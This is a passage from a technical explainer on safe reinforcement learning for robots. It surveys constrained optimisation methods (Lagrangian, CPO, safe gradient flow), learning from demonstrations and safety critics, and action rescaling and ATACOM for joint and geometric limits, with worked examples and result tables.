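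To compare whole training runs, they added up the amount by which each policy exceeded the limit. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) uses a similar measure called "cost regret". Because only the excess counts, a very cautious policy late in training can't cancel out the violations of an early one.

The improvement may not carry over to every set-up. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and a plain Lagrangian method on its tasks, even after considerable tuning. None of the Lagrangian methods converged on the paper's simulated reaching-arm task. I think PID control is worth trying because it takes little effort, but I would not rely on it for guarantees.

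### From an average to a probability

A budget that permits a crash in one of every ten episodes is far too loose for a robot working near people. The designer can lower it. Without discounting, a budget of d also limits the probability of a violation to at most d, provided every violation has a cost of at least 1. With discounting, the probability can exceed d.

Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) restore it in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*. They define a safe set of states and measure the expected discounted time that the robot spends in it:

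U = E[1(s₀ is safe) + γ·1(s₁ is safe) + γ²·1(s₂ is safe) + …]

Each 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in parentheses is true and 0 otherwise. A robot that never leaves the safe set has U = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

Suppose a run leaves the safe set for the first time at step t, no later than step T. It loses at least γᵗ of safe time, and since later steps count for less, this is at least γᵀ. If such runs happen with probability q, the expected loss is at least q·γᵀ. To keep q at or below δ, it is therefore enough to require

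U ≥ 1/(1 − γ) − δ·γᵀ

With γ = 0.99, T = 100 and δ = 0.1, γᵀ is about 0.366 and the threshold is 99.963 out of 100. A policy that reaches this threshold stays safe through step 100 with at least 90% probability. If each unsafe step has a cost of one, the equivalent budget for discounted cost is about 0.037.

The theorem in the later version gives the threshold as (1 − δγᵀ(1 − γ))/(1 − γ), which is the same as the expression above. An earlier version reaches the same value through a slack variable. But the later version's proof contains a misprint, (1 − δ[1 − γᵀ(1 − γ)])/(1 − γ), which would set the threshold at only 90.04. This would permit a loss of almost 10 units of safe time. Since a violation at step 100 may reduce safe time by only 0.37, the misprinted threshold would not guarantee any level of safety.

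The correct threshold can be much stricter than the designer intended. A policy with a 1% chance of spending the first 100 steps outside the safe set loses about 0.63 units on average. This is 17 times the permitted loss, although the policy's risk of a violation is only a tenth of the permitted 10%. The problem may even have no solution. Paternain and colleagues guarantee that one exists if some policy stays safe forever with a probability of at least 99.963%, which is a strong assumption for a 90% guarantee over 100 steps.

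The guarantee applies to the finished policy. Paternain and colleagues describe their problem as "learning safety, as compared to learning safely", and they do not guarantee safety during training.

### Rare states and bad episodes

An average over episodes can also hide how high the cost gets in the worst ones. *Saute RL* uses data collected during training to report the spread of costs for a simulated car that drives to goals among hazards.

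| Method | Mean cost | Exceeded in 10% of episodes | Exceeded in 1% of episodes | Mean task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68 | 2.96 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 16.75 | 53 | 73 | 2.91 |
| PID Lagrangian | 13.72 | 48 | 83 | 2.91 |
| Lagrangian with a CVaR limit | 1.02 | 0 | 39 | 2.72 |
| Sauté | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 2.81 |

PID control gave a mean cost almost a third lower than with no constraint, but the worst 1% of episodes were worse than with no constraint. Limiting the CVaR helped a great deal. The Sauté method adds the remaining cost budget to the state, so the policy can take fewer risks as the budget runs out. It almost eliminated the cost but lowered the task score by about 5%.

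A robot can also meet a limit on average cost while being dangerous in rare starting states. Suppose it starts 99% of its runs in an open hall, with no risk, and the other 1% at the top of a staircase, with an expected cost of 5. Its average cost is 0.05, which is within a budget of 0.1, but in the runs that start on the staircase, anyone standing below is exposed to an expected cost 50 times the budget.

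A *uniform constraint* closes this loophole by applying the limit to every state the robot can reach:

C(π, s) ≤ d for every reachable state s

C(π, s) is the expected cost from state s onwards. The multiplier λ is now a function of the state rather than a single number, because the penalty must be heavy on the staircase and zero in the hall. *Objective suppression* achieves something similar by giving the task reward less weight wherever a learned estimate of future cost is high.

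Both approaches depend on estimates for individual states, which are likely to be worst in states the robot has seldom visited. A uniform constraint can also be impossible to satisfy. If the robot can reach a state in which a crash is unavoidable, no policy meets a limit below one crash there. The limit still applies to the expected cost, so a single run can exceed it.

### Limiting each policy update

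The Lagrangian method lets early policies exceed the cost limit, because λ has to build up before it has any effect. Convergence proofs often assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy, which makes this problem worse. Starting with a high λ does not reliably fix it. When Achiam and colleagues started λ at 1,000 on two simple tasks, the robot kept to the limit but could earn much less reward. They also argue that a high starting value gives no protection once λ has come down. On the circle task, the four-legged robot kept roughly to its limit until it learned to run, after about 350 updates. Its cost then rose too quickly for λ to keep up.

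Their own algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), tries to keep every policy within the budget. At each update it looks for the best new policy that meets two conditions. The predicted cost must be within the limit, and the new policy must stay close to the old one, inside a *trust region*:

C(π_old) + (predicted change in cost) ≤ d

average KL divergence between π_new and π_old ≤ κ

The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, here the two policies' distributions over actions. CPO predicts the change in cost before the robot tries out the new policy. It takes the states that the old policy visited and estimates how the new policy's actions would change the future cost from there. But the new policy will visit somewhat different states, so the prediction contains an error that grows with the distance between the two policies.

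Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on the resulting violation:

C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2κ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the most that the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost in any state. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400ε. If the new actions add 0.01 to the expected cost in the worst state, the bound allows the robot to exceed its budget by 14. With γ = 0.9, it allows an excess of only 0.13. Actual violations are usually much smaller than these worst cases, but for the long horizons common in robotics the bound is too loose to certify that a policy is safe.

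A version of the update with a stricter condition would satisfy the constraint exactly, but its steps would be too small to be practical. To handle neural networks with thousands of parameters, CPO also approximates the return and the cost as linear near the current policy and estimates both from a limited sample of episodes. It then shortens the step until the predicted cost is acceptable. If no permitted step would bring the policy back within the cost limit, CPO ignores the reward and takes a step to reduce the cost. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) observes that such recovery is often difficult and may not always work well in practice.

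Achiam and colleagues create a safety margin by adding a risk term to the cost of actual violations. This term is a learned model's estimate of the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. In their simulations, the margin almost completely offset the approximation errors. CPO stayed close to its limits with a point-like robot, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid, whereas the primal-dual method often over- or under-corrected.

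Stooke and colleagues cite a later Safety Gym benchmark in which simple Lagrangian methods matched or outperformed CPO, with less computation per update. CPO is still a starting point for new work, such as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on its trust-region update.

### Keeping safe policies safe

*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) replaces CPO's straight-line prediction with a more pessimistic one. Its approach is based on the safe gradient flow, a constrained optimisation method whose path never leaves the permitted region. "Anytime" means that an engineer can stop training after any update and still have a policy within the budget.

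Let x be the change in the policy's parameters, and let ∇C describe how the cost responds to small changes. The algorithm picks the x that most improves the return, with a charge for large steps, subject to

αh(C − d) + ∇C·x + |x|²/(2h) ≤ 0

where α and h are settings. The last term on the left makes the method pessimistic. It allows for the cost curving upwards away from the straight-line prediction, and if h is small enough, it covers the worst possible curvature. The first term controls how quickly the policy may approach the limit. With exact values of C and ∇C, an update can use up at most a fraction αh of the remaining budget. With α = 1 and h = 0.5, a policy that is 10 units below the limit will still be at least 5 units below it after the update.

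In practice the robot has to estimate C and ∇C from episodes, and Mestres and colleagues calculated how many it needs. If the current policy appears to be within the budget, the next one is within it with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ, provided that the number of episodes N satisfies

N > 2σ²·ln(1/δ) / M²

and a similar condition for the gradients, which grows with the number of policy parameters. Here σ is the largest discounted cost an episode can have, and M is a margin that depends on the distance to the limit and the size of the step. Halving the margin quadruples the number of episodes.

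The formula can require a very large number of episodes. For episodes of about 50 steps with a cost of at most 1 per step, γ = 0.98 and δ = 0.05 (which gives a 90% guarantee for one update), estimating the cost alone requires about 6,200 episodes with a margin of 1 and about 620,000 with a margin of 0.1.

Mestres and colleagues used far fewer episodes in their simulations, with 100 per update for a point-like robot and 200 for a wheeled robot. Each robot learned to reach a target among five obstacles. The table shows the share of policies during training whose estimated cost was within the limit, and the average return near the end of training.

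| Method | Point robot: within limit | Point robot: return | Wheeled robot: within limit | Wheeled robot: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual, λ starts at 0 | 26.68% | −52.99 | 2.17% | −60.54 |
| Primal-dual, λ starts at 4 | 85.37% | −55.53 | 83.28% | −60.66 |
| CPO | 99.88% | −41.33 | 99.72% | −61.52 |
| Safe gradient flow | 99.96% | −39.95 | 99.83% | −48.01 |

The safe gradient flow and CPO stayed within the limit almost equally well, and differed most clearly in the wheeled robot's return. In a separate test of the safe gradient flow, fewer than 0.4% of policies broke the limit even with 10 episodes per update, and none did with 400. Mestres and colleagues suggest that their formula is conservative for this task.

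A policy that stays within the limit may still collide with obstacles in many runs. Ignoring discounting, the paper's own calculation shows that the point robot's limit guarantees only that at least half of the runs avoid the obstacles. The wheeled robot's limit is looser, and by the same calculation it guarantees nothing. The real collision rates may have been much lower than the limits allow, but the reported percentages are of policies that stayed within the limit, not of runs without collisions.

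The amount of experience needed is also a problem for real robots. Training the point robot took 1,500 updates of 100 episodes each, which at 0.1 seconds per step would mean about 210 hours of continuous movement. The formula also assumes that the episodes are independent and start from the same distribution of states, so the robot has to be returned to a suitable starting position 150,000 times. A simulator does this instantly, but a walking robot that has fallen over needs a person, a hoist or a reliable way of getting up.

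*Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) extends the method to learn from the episodes of earlier policies, which reduces the need for new ones. It gives more weight to episodes that the current policy would have been likely to produce. Each weight is a product over all the steps of an episode, so a few episodes can dominate the estimate. In the simulations, the method learned fastest when the weights were clipped to between 0.8 and 1.2. But clipping distorts the estimates, and the safety theorem assumes unclipped weights, so the guarantee does not strictly cover the version that learned fastest.

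The extension also handles several constraints and covers a whole sequence of updates. With q constraints and H updates, all the policies stay within their limits with a probability of at least 1 − 2qHδ. For one constraint and 1,500 updates, a 95% guarantee requires δ to be about 0.000017. Because the number of episodes depends on the logarithm of δ, the cost estimate needs only about 2.7 times as many episodes per update as a 95% guarantee for a single update with the same margin. Mestres and colleagues have tested both versions only in simulation and list physical hardware as future work.

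The guarantee also requires an initial policy that is safe or nearly safe. For the point robot, Mestres and colleagues built one that steered away from the obstacles, which required knowing where they were. For the wheeled robot, they found it difficult to construct any safe policy except standing still, so they started with random parameters. These initial policies typically exceeded the limit, and the algorithm had to bring them within it. The simulation showed that the method can recover from an unsafe start, but a real robot would have had collisions before it recovered.

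## Giving the robot experience before it explores

The safe gradient flow works best when the first policy is already safe or nearly so, but such a policy can be hard to construct. Showing a robot what to do is often easier than writing it down, so the simplest form of knowledge incorporation gives the robot data, such as recorded demonstrations, before or while it explores.

The best argument for this approach is that a robot that starts near competent behaviour is less likely to try dangerous actions. In the example of the carriage 0.30 m from a wall, any acceleration above about −0.95 m/s² makes a crash unavoidable, and a random policy picks one about 74% of the time. If the carriage instead imitates a driver who brakes at 1.5 m/s², and explores by adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s², it picks an unsafe action only about 3% of the time, even without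 a model or a penalty. Over a hundred passes, however, the chance of at least one crash is still about 97%.

### From imitation to practice

The usual way to start from demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*, which trains the policy to reproduce the recorded actions. It minimises

|π(s₁) − a₁|² + |π(s₂) − a₂|² + …

where aᵢ is the demonstrator's action in state sᵢ. Reinforcement learning then improves the policy. García and Fernández note that this saves much of the random search at the start, but they don't consider it sufficient for safety. Later exploration can take the robot into states that the demonstrations don't cover, where it has no information on how to act.

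Switching from imitation to practice is itself risky. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes an early collapse in performance when a pretrained policy starts to learn from new experience. To counter this, it penalises KL divergence from the pretrained policy and gradually removes the penalty. This worked better than keeping the penalty fixed or leaving it out.

Another option is to keep the demonstrations in the training data or add the imitation error above to the learning objective. In *Correcting Persistent Failures in Point-Cloud Grasping Policies using Human Demonstrations* (2026), a pretrained policy succeeded in 33.1% of a set of difficult grasps that it had not seen demonstrated. Reinforcement learning alone raised its success rate on the ordinary test objects by about 20 percentage points but lowered it by about 10 points on the difficult grasps. Mixing in demonstrations produced the same gain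 without the loss. The experiment measured success rather than safety, but it shows that a robot can lose skills it learned from demonstrations.

### Advice from a teacher

A teacher can help in the states that the demonstrations missed, if somebody notices when help is needed. In Clouse's Ask for help algorithm, which García and Fernández describe, the robot can ask when it rates all its actions about equally. This works badly in a maze, where most actions are about equally good. In García and Fernández's own method, the robot asks when its current state is too far from any state in memory. They concede that with a fixed distance the robot may ask too late, so in a later version advice becomes more likely as the distance grows.

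Some methods average the teacher's action with the robot's, which can be dangerous near obstacles. If the teacher steers left around a pillar and the robot steers right, the averaged action steers the robot into the pillar.

The teacher can also decide when to step in. In *ALOE* (2026), a person watches a robot arm handle a phone and takes over when the arm is about to drop or damage it. The person intervenes often at first and less as the policy improves. *HiL-ResRL* (2026) adds an emergency reset for dangerous states that the operator can't correct. Both methods require the operator's constant attention, and the corrections are not always good. *ROVE* (2026) reports that people often correct humanoid robots hesitantly or wrongly because the whole body and hands are difficult to control remotely, and that a robot can learn these errors if it treats every correction as expert.

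### Carrying over a sense of danger

A robot can also transfer what it has learned about failures from one task to another. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a *safety critic*, a neural network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a failure. The critic is trained while the robot practises an easier task where failures are tolerable, and then restricts the robot's actions in a harder task. The designer only has to provide a signal that indicates when a failure, such as a fall, has occurred.

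The critic's estimate Q is 1 in a failure state. In any other state it is

Q(s, a) = γₛ × E[Q(s′, a′)]

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γₛ is a discount factor for safety. Training makes the two sides agree on recorded experience. A fall therefore raises the estimate for the step just before it, then for the step before that, and so on.

In the new task, the robot draws several candidate actions from its policy and discards those whose Q exceeds a threshold ε. It picks one of the rest, favouring those more likely under the policy. If every candidate is too risky, it takes the one with the lowest Q. The critic is therefore a safety filter too, but it relies on earlier experience instead of a model. Training with a Lagrangian multiplier also teaches the policy to prefer actions that pass this filter.

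A poor early policy may follow a safe action with a dangerous one, and a critic trained on those attempts would rate the safe action as dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained their critic on recent attempts in which the critic was already screening actions.

They tested the method on three simulated tasks:

- **Navigation:** The robot could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer way round, while random noise disturbed its movements. It fell in 1% of attempts while learning. With ε = 0.05 it took the detour, and with ε = 0.2 it risked the bridge.
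- **Walking:** A four-legged robot practised at 0.3 m/s and then had to reach 0.4 m/s. It fell about 5% of the time while learning. Without a safety critic, the same underlying algorithm fell about three times as often.
- **In-hand manipulation:** A five-fingered hand had to rotate a cube further than in practice. It dropped the cube less often than with any of the other methods, but the version without a critic became better at the task.

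These rates don't include failures during practice. The walking robot practised for 500,000 steps, as long as it spent on the new task, and the hand practised for a million, twice as long. With this method, many of the failures happen during practice instead, where they do less harm.

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that every policy in the new task keeps its discounted probability of failure below ε. The proof needs four assumptions, which they don't claim hold in their experiments:

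- The critic's estimates are exactly right.
- Any action that can cause a failure at the next step does so with a probability above ε.
- The practice data cover all the states and actions of the new task.
- Every state that isn't yet a failure has a safe action.

The carriage violates the last assumption just before it hits the wall.

Even if all four hold, discounting weakens the guarantee. The default settings were ε = 0.1 and γₛ = 0.7, so a fall that is certain to happen in seven steps gets a Q of 0.7⁷, or about 0.08, and the critic allows it. A 4% risk of falling at each step gives a Q of about 0.085, which is also below ε, although the robot would have a 98% chance of falling within a hundred steps.

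Safety information learned on one task can also be slightly wrong for another. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) transferred such information between two simulated navigation tasks. Robots that used it unchanged met their cost limit sooner, but robots that learned their own from scratch on the new task performed better in the end, because the dangerous states differed between the tasks.

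### Gentler learning on a real arm

MoDem is an algorithm that learns manipulation from camera images and a few demonstrations. It trains a *world model*, which predicts the results of actions, and uses it to plan a few steps ahead. *MoDem-V2* (Lancaster, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) reports that MoDem was too aggressive for a real robot arm. When the arm had to push a block up an incline, it pressed so hard that it triggered a safety fault within its first two exploration episodes, despite limits on its speed, acceleration and torque.

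The cause was over-optimism. The world model had seen only actions close to the demonstrations, but MoDem used it to compare actions from the entire range. Some untried actions looked good only because the model was wrong about them. MoDem-V2 makes three changes:

- **Staying close to the policy:** The planner considers actions that the learned policy proposes, instead of sampling from the entire range.
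- **A gradual handover:** At first the robot takes all its actions from the cloned policy. The probability that it uses the planner instead rises steadily from 0 to 1, in most cases over 100,000 steps.
- **A charge for disagreement:** Five separately trained networks estimate the value of each plan. The plan's score is their mean minus ten times their standard deviation.

For example, suppose the five estimates for an unfamiliar plan average 8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and those for a familiar plan average 6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The scores are 3 and 5, so the robot chooses the familiar plan.

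Lancaster and colleagues tested the method on pushing an object across a table, pushing one up an incline, lifting a juice container out of a bin and turning a bottle upright in the hand. In simulation, they counted a violation whenever the robot exceeded the manufacturer's torque limits or pressed with more than 100 N. MoDem and MoDem-V2 both had few violations while they relied on the cloned policy. When exploration began, MoDem's violations rose sharply and its success rate dropped, whereas MoDem-V2 generally had far fewer violations and learned as fast or faster. The changes worked best together. In the bin task, using only one of them, either staying close to the policy or penalizing disagreement, caused more violations than MoDem.

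On the real arm, MoDem-V2 started from ten demonstrations per task and clearly exceeded the cloned policy's success rate on all four tasks after about two hours of practice or less. A handover of 100,000 steps takes 2.2 hours at 12.5 decisions per second, so the cloned policy probably still chose some of the actions when training ended. Lancaster and colleagues did not evaluate the original MoDem on the real arm because they judged it too unsafe.

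They also tested whether a penalty for high torque could have the same effect. In simulation, they added the penalty to the original MoDem and varied its weight over three orders of magnitude. It sometimes reduced torque later in training, but the large spike at the start of exploration remained. On the bottle task, the penalty stopped the robot from learning at all. The demonstrations and the cautious planner, by contrast, affect the first exploratory action.

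### Learning what to avoid in a simulator

*SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) used safety critics on a real wheeled robot with an arm. The robot watches one video of a person doing a household task, such as putting an item in a refrigerator, and tries variations of the person's movements. Separate critics check each variation for arm or base collisions, joint-limit violations, excessive force, a slipping grasp and dropped objects. The critics learn from random and deliberately disturbed movements in a simulator, so training them doesn't require failures on the real robot.

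If no variation looks safe, the robot reverses its last movement and tries something else, such as a different grasp. Each critic evaluates only one step ahead, so it would detect danger too late for the carriage. This limitation matters less for a robot that moves in short steps and can stop between them.

Across seven tasks, 0.6% of the robot's actions were unsafe when it explored with critics, compared with 14.2% without them. Policies that imitated safe movements from the simulator still had unsafe action rates of 9.5% and 10.8%. In this experiment, simulated experience was much more useful for recognising danger than for learning what to do.

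With five attempts per task, the robot completed each task at least 40% of the time. Copying the person's movements directly never completed a task. The critics sometimes rejected safe actions, which lowered success in some parts of the tasks. They can also detect only the types of failure that somebody listed beforehand, and reversing a movement can't undo dropping an object.

### Fine-tuning pretrained robots

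Many recent robots start from a *vision-language-action model*, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Training such a model on safe examples makes it safer, but not safe enough. In simulation tests by *CarryOn* (2026), a model fine-tuned on 19,664 safe demonstrations still violated safety in 52.6% of episodes. Adding a separate check on its actions reduced this to 6.1%. *MANIGUARD* (2026) found that fine-tuning on safety-annotated data made every policy it tested safer, but 6 to 21% of their successful runs still broke a safety rule.

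One reason may be that successful demonstrations contain few examples of what to avoid. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) added one collision example for every nine successes and reduced the collision rate by 5.34% compared with behaviour cloning.

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used demonstrations of failure and of recovery from near-failure, as well as of success. A world model learned to predict failures a few steps ahead, and a separate recovery policy took over when the predicted risk was too high. On a real Franka arm, the method reduced failures during fine-tuning by an average of 73.1% over three tasks, with 50 episodes of training for each. In simulation the reduction was 43.6%, which still left about 880 to 3,400 failed episodes per task in a million steps.

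Collecting the failure data also takes work. For the real arm, an operator spent 30 to 60 minutes per task recording demonstrations, and deliberately steered the arm into failures in some of them. This is safer than letting an untrained policy discover the failures, but only if the operator can stage them harmlessly.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same pretrained policies with constrained optimisation. On a simulated pushing task, their method reached an average return of 4,594, compared with 421 for a Lagrangian method and 156 for CPO. The researchers suspect that the constrained objectives pull the policy away from what it learned in pretraining. If so, combining a good starting policy with a cost budget won't always work well.

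Other methods move the exploration into a learned model. *Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning* (2026) runs a humanoid's policy without exploration noise in the target environment and adds randomness only inside its world model. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a policy in a video world model that also predicts unsafe contact. In tests on a real Franka arm, it had the highest average rate of safe success among the methods compared. Errors in the learned model can still carry over to the robot.

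### Changed scenes and poor demonstrations

Prior experience helps a robot only while its environment resembles the one the experience came from. Sun, Van and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained an arm to reach past a small obstacle, and it collided when they replaced the obstacle with a larger one. They then retrained it in simulation with different demonstrations and counted the episodes, out of 3,000, in which a finger touched the obstacle or the wall. Without demonstrations, the average was 422 episodes.

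| Demonstrations | Imitation term | Imitation term with filter | Separate imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert policy | 671 | 539 | 220–249 |
| Poor policy | 728 | 831 | 149–171 |
| Person, reaching the goal | 514 | 425 | 124–134 |
| Person, stopping short of the goal | 1,303 | 1,375 | 246–319 |

The imitation term adds the cloning error to the policy's objective. The filter ignores a demonstrated action if the robot's own action has a higher estimated value. Neither version reduced contact compared with using no demonstrations, even when the demonstrations came from an expert policy. The incomplete human demonstrations roughly tripled contact. One operator needed 230 attempts in virtual reality to record ten demonstrations that reached the goal without touching anything.

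The separate imitation network proposes an alternative action that affects only the robot's estimates of future reward. Because the network doesn't constrain the policy directly, the policy is freer to depart from a bad example. This method had the fewest contacts in the table, but its advantage depended on the scene. When a tall box replaced the original obstacle, the robot averaged 785 episodes with contact using the separate network and 134 using the plain imitation term.

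## Building physical limits into the robot's choice of actions

Demonstrations and simulated practice make dangerous actions less likely, but engineers often know some of the dangers exactly. A manufacturer publishes how far and how fast each joint of an arm can turn, and geometry gives the position of the hand for any set of joint angles. A designer can write this knowledge as equations and use them to give the policy only safe actions to choose from.

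For the carriage 0.30 m from the wall, the safe accelerations run from −2 to about −0.95 m/s². A neural network's output m usually lies between −1 and 1, so the designer can stretch that interval over the safe range:

a = −2 + (1 + m)/2 × 1.05

An output of −1 now means full braking, 1 means an acceleration of −0.95 m/s², and 0 means about −1.48 m/s². The carriage can still stop no matter what the network outputs, even before training, so the action doesn't need to be checked afterwards.

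The safe range changes at every step. After an output of 0, the next range runs from −2 to about −1.35 m/s². After an output of 1, the carriage has exactly its stopping distance left, so the next range contains only −2 and the carriage must brake at that rate until it stops. Far from the wall, the range is the full −2 to 2, and an output of 0 means coasting. The policy therefore needs the distance and speed as inputs to learn what its outputs do.

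### Joint limits on an arm

*Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, by Jonas Kiemel and Torsten Kröger, applies this rescaling to robot arms. Each joint has limits on its position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Too much jerk shortens the life of the joints and makes the arm vibrate.

At each decision, the network outputs one number m per joint. The method converts it into the acceleration that the joint should have at the next decision:

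a_next = a_low + (1 + m)/2 × (a_high − a_low)

Between decisions the acceleration changes along a straight line, so the jerk is constant. Finding a_low and a_high is the difficult part. For a_high, the method calculates one upper bound for each type of limit and takes the smallest. The bounds for acceleration and jerk are simple, but those for velocity and position have to account for the joint's later motion. The joint must be able to reduce its acceleration to zero by the time it reaches its top speed, and its speed to zero by the time it reaches the end of its range.

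For example, suppose a joint turns at 0.8 rad/s and its speed limit is 1 rad/s. Its acceleration is 1 rad/s², its jerk limit is 20 rad/s³ and decisions come every 0.1 seconds. The jerk limit alone would allow an acceleration of 3 rad/s² at the next decision. By then the joint would be turning at exactly 1 rad/s, which is still permitted. But removing an acceleration of 3 rad/s² takes another 0.15 seconds, in which the joint would speed up to 1.225 rad/s. The highest acceptable value x therefore satisfies

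0.8 + 0.1 × (1 + x)/2 + x²/(2 × 20) = 1

which gives about 1.65 rad/s². Kiemel (2024), in *Online Generation of Safely Executable Robot Trajectories Using Reinforcement Learning*, derives the general formula. He then uses a slightly smaller value, so that the joint reaches its limit exactly at a decision step and doesn't start to oscillate.

Kiemel also explains why the joint always has a valid action. At each decision, an upper trajectory starts with the highest safe acceleration and a lower one starts with the lowest. Both bring the joint to a stop without breaking any limit. The output m fixes where the actual trajectory lies between them. With m = 0.5, its position, velocity, acceleration and jerk all lie 75% of the way from the lower trajectory to the upper one. These values are permitted because any value between two permitted values is also permitted. If the joint kept to this 75%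 line after the next decision, it would stop within all its limits. So the next decision has at least one valid action, and the same argument applies to the decision after that. Sometimes the two trajectories coincide, and the joint has only one way to continue.

Kiemel and Kröger trained a simulated seven-joint KUKA arm to move all its joints as fast as possible. The best policy swings each joint from one end of its range to the other, so the task encourages violations of the joint limits. They compared their method with two penalties. The hard penalty set the reward to zero whenever a joint exceeded a position or velocity limit, and the soft penalty gradually reduced the reward once a joint passed 50% of a limit. The table shows results for 1,000 five-second trajectories per trained policy, with speed as a fraction of the limit.

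| Method | Average speed, 240 decisions/s | Trajectories with a violation | Average speed, 20 decisions/s | Trajectories with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled actions | 0.91 | 0% | 0.88 | 0% |
| Soft penalty | 0.51 | 8.0% | 0.44 | 1.2% |
| Hard penalty | 0.71 | 52.7% | 0.58 | 41.5% |

The best possible speed was 0.92 in both cases. The hard penalty was not very severe, since the robot lost only that step's reward for a violation. A heavier penalty would probably have prevented more violations, but it could hardly have matched the speed, because penalties encourage the robot to keep away from the limits and this task rewards it for using them fully.

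Kiemel and Kröger also trained the arm to balance a ball on a plate while roughly following a given path. When the ball had to stay in place, the policy succeeded in 99.4% of attempts at 20 decisions per second but only 0.5% at 240. At the higher rate, the robot's controller smoothed out the rapid changes and the ball reacted late, which made it harder to connect an action with its result. A guarantee that holds at low rates is therefore valuable. Reflexxes, an existing motion library that assumes continuous control, exceeded position and velocity limits at 10 decisions per second. The policy trained at 20 decisions per second also worked on a real arm.

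The guarantee covers the commanded trajectory. It also holds for the real joints if the controller follows the commands accurately, which requires that the arm doesn't hit anything and its motors can produce the necessary torque. The rescaling ensures neither, so Kiemel handles collisions and torque limits separately, with backup trajectories.

### Constraints that involve several joints

Each joint limit applies to only one joint, so the method can calculate a separate range for each. Separate ranges don't work for a table edge, because the position of the hand depends on all the joints together. Whether the elbow may move depends on what the shoulder is doing.

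ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold", handles such constraints. *Robot Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Tateo and colleagues, 2022) introduced it, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) developed the version described below. It works like movement on a sphere, where a point whose velocity is always tangent to the surface never leaves it.

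Take a point robot that moves in a plane and directly controls its velocities u_x and u_y. There is a wall at x = 1 m, so the constraint is

k = x − 1 ≤ 0

ATACOM first turns this inequality into an equation by adding a *slack variable* μ, which can't be negative:

x − 1 + μ = 0

Here μ is the distance to the wall. All combinations of x, y and μ that satisfy the equation form a flat surface in three dimensions, the *constraint manifold*. The robot is on the correct side of the wall as long as it stays on this surface and μ isn't negative.

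To stay on the surface, any change in x must be balanced by an opposite change in μ. ATACOM lets μ change at the rate α·u_μ, where u_μ is an artificial extra command and α is a number that shrinks to zero as μ does, for example α = 10μ with μ in metres. The closer the robot is to the wall, the more slowly μ can change, so in continuous time it never reaches zero. The condition for staying on the surface is

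u_x + α·u_μ = 0

or, in matrix form, J·(u_x, u_y, u_μ) = 0 with J = [1, 0, α]. J is the constraint's *Jacobian* with respect to the commands, which lists how strongly each command changes the left side of the equation. The commands that J turns into zero form its *null space*. Here this space has two directions:

b₁ = (α, 0, −1) / √(1 + α²)

b₂ = (0, 1, 0)

The policy outputs two numbers, w₁ and w₂, which set how far to go in each direction. The robot's actual velocities are then

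u_x = w₁·α / √(1 + α²)

u_y = w₂

If the policy outputs w₁ = 1 m/s, the robot approaches the wall at 0.95 m/s when it is 30 cm away, 0.71 m/s at 10 cm and 0.10 m/s at 1 cm. It can move along the wall at full speed throughout. The policy can therefore explore with random numbers, and the method works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. As a side effect, the same factor slows the robot when it moves away from the wall.

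When a robot has many joints and constraints, a computer has to find the null space numerically. Standard routines can reverse one of its directions between two neighbouring states, so the same output could move the arm left at one moment and right at the next. Liu and colleagues prevent this by rotating the directions to match the original motor commands as closely as possible.

### Correcting drift

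Two more terms complete the controller:

command = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ − J⁺ψ − λJ⁺c

J⁺, the *pseudoinverse* of J, gives the smallest command that changes the constraint at a rate of one. In the example, J⁺ is (1, 0, α)/(1 + α²).

The ψ term compensates for changes that the policy didn't cause. If the wall moves towards the robot at 0.2 m/s, ψ is 0.2. The robot then retreats at almost 0.2 m/s when it is nearly touching the wall, at 0.1 m/s when it is 10 cm away and at 0.02 m/s when it is 30 cm away. If the wall moves away, Liu and colleagues set ψ to zero so that the robot doesn't follow it.

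The last term brings the robot back after a violation. In this term, c is the error in the equation, x − 1 + μ. It is zero on the safe side of the wall because ATACOM calculates μ from the robot's position. If the robot is 1 mm past the wall, c is about 0.001 m, and with λ = 10 per second the robot moves back at 10 mm/s. The term also limits the effect of disturbances. A disturbance that pushes the robot towards the wall at up to 0.05 m/s can take it at most 5 mm past the wall.

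ATACOM needs this correction even with a perfect model, because a digital controller holds each command until the next decision. With α = 10μ, a top speed of 1 m/s and 50 decisions per second, the robot covers at most a fifth of the remaining distance in one step, so it never reaches the wall. With α = 100μ, it could move almost freely until it was very close, but from 1 cm away it would move at 0.71 m/s, cover 14 mm in one step and end 4 mm past the wall. So designers have to choose between restricting movement near the limits and accepting small violations, unless they can make the controller faster. ATACOM's developers concede in Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) that violations in discrete time can be made arbitrarily small but not zero.

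### What the ATACOM guarantee requires

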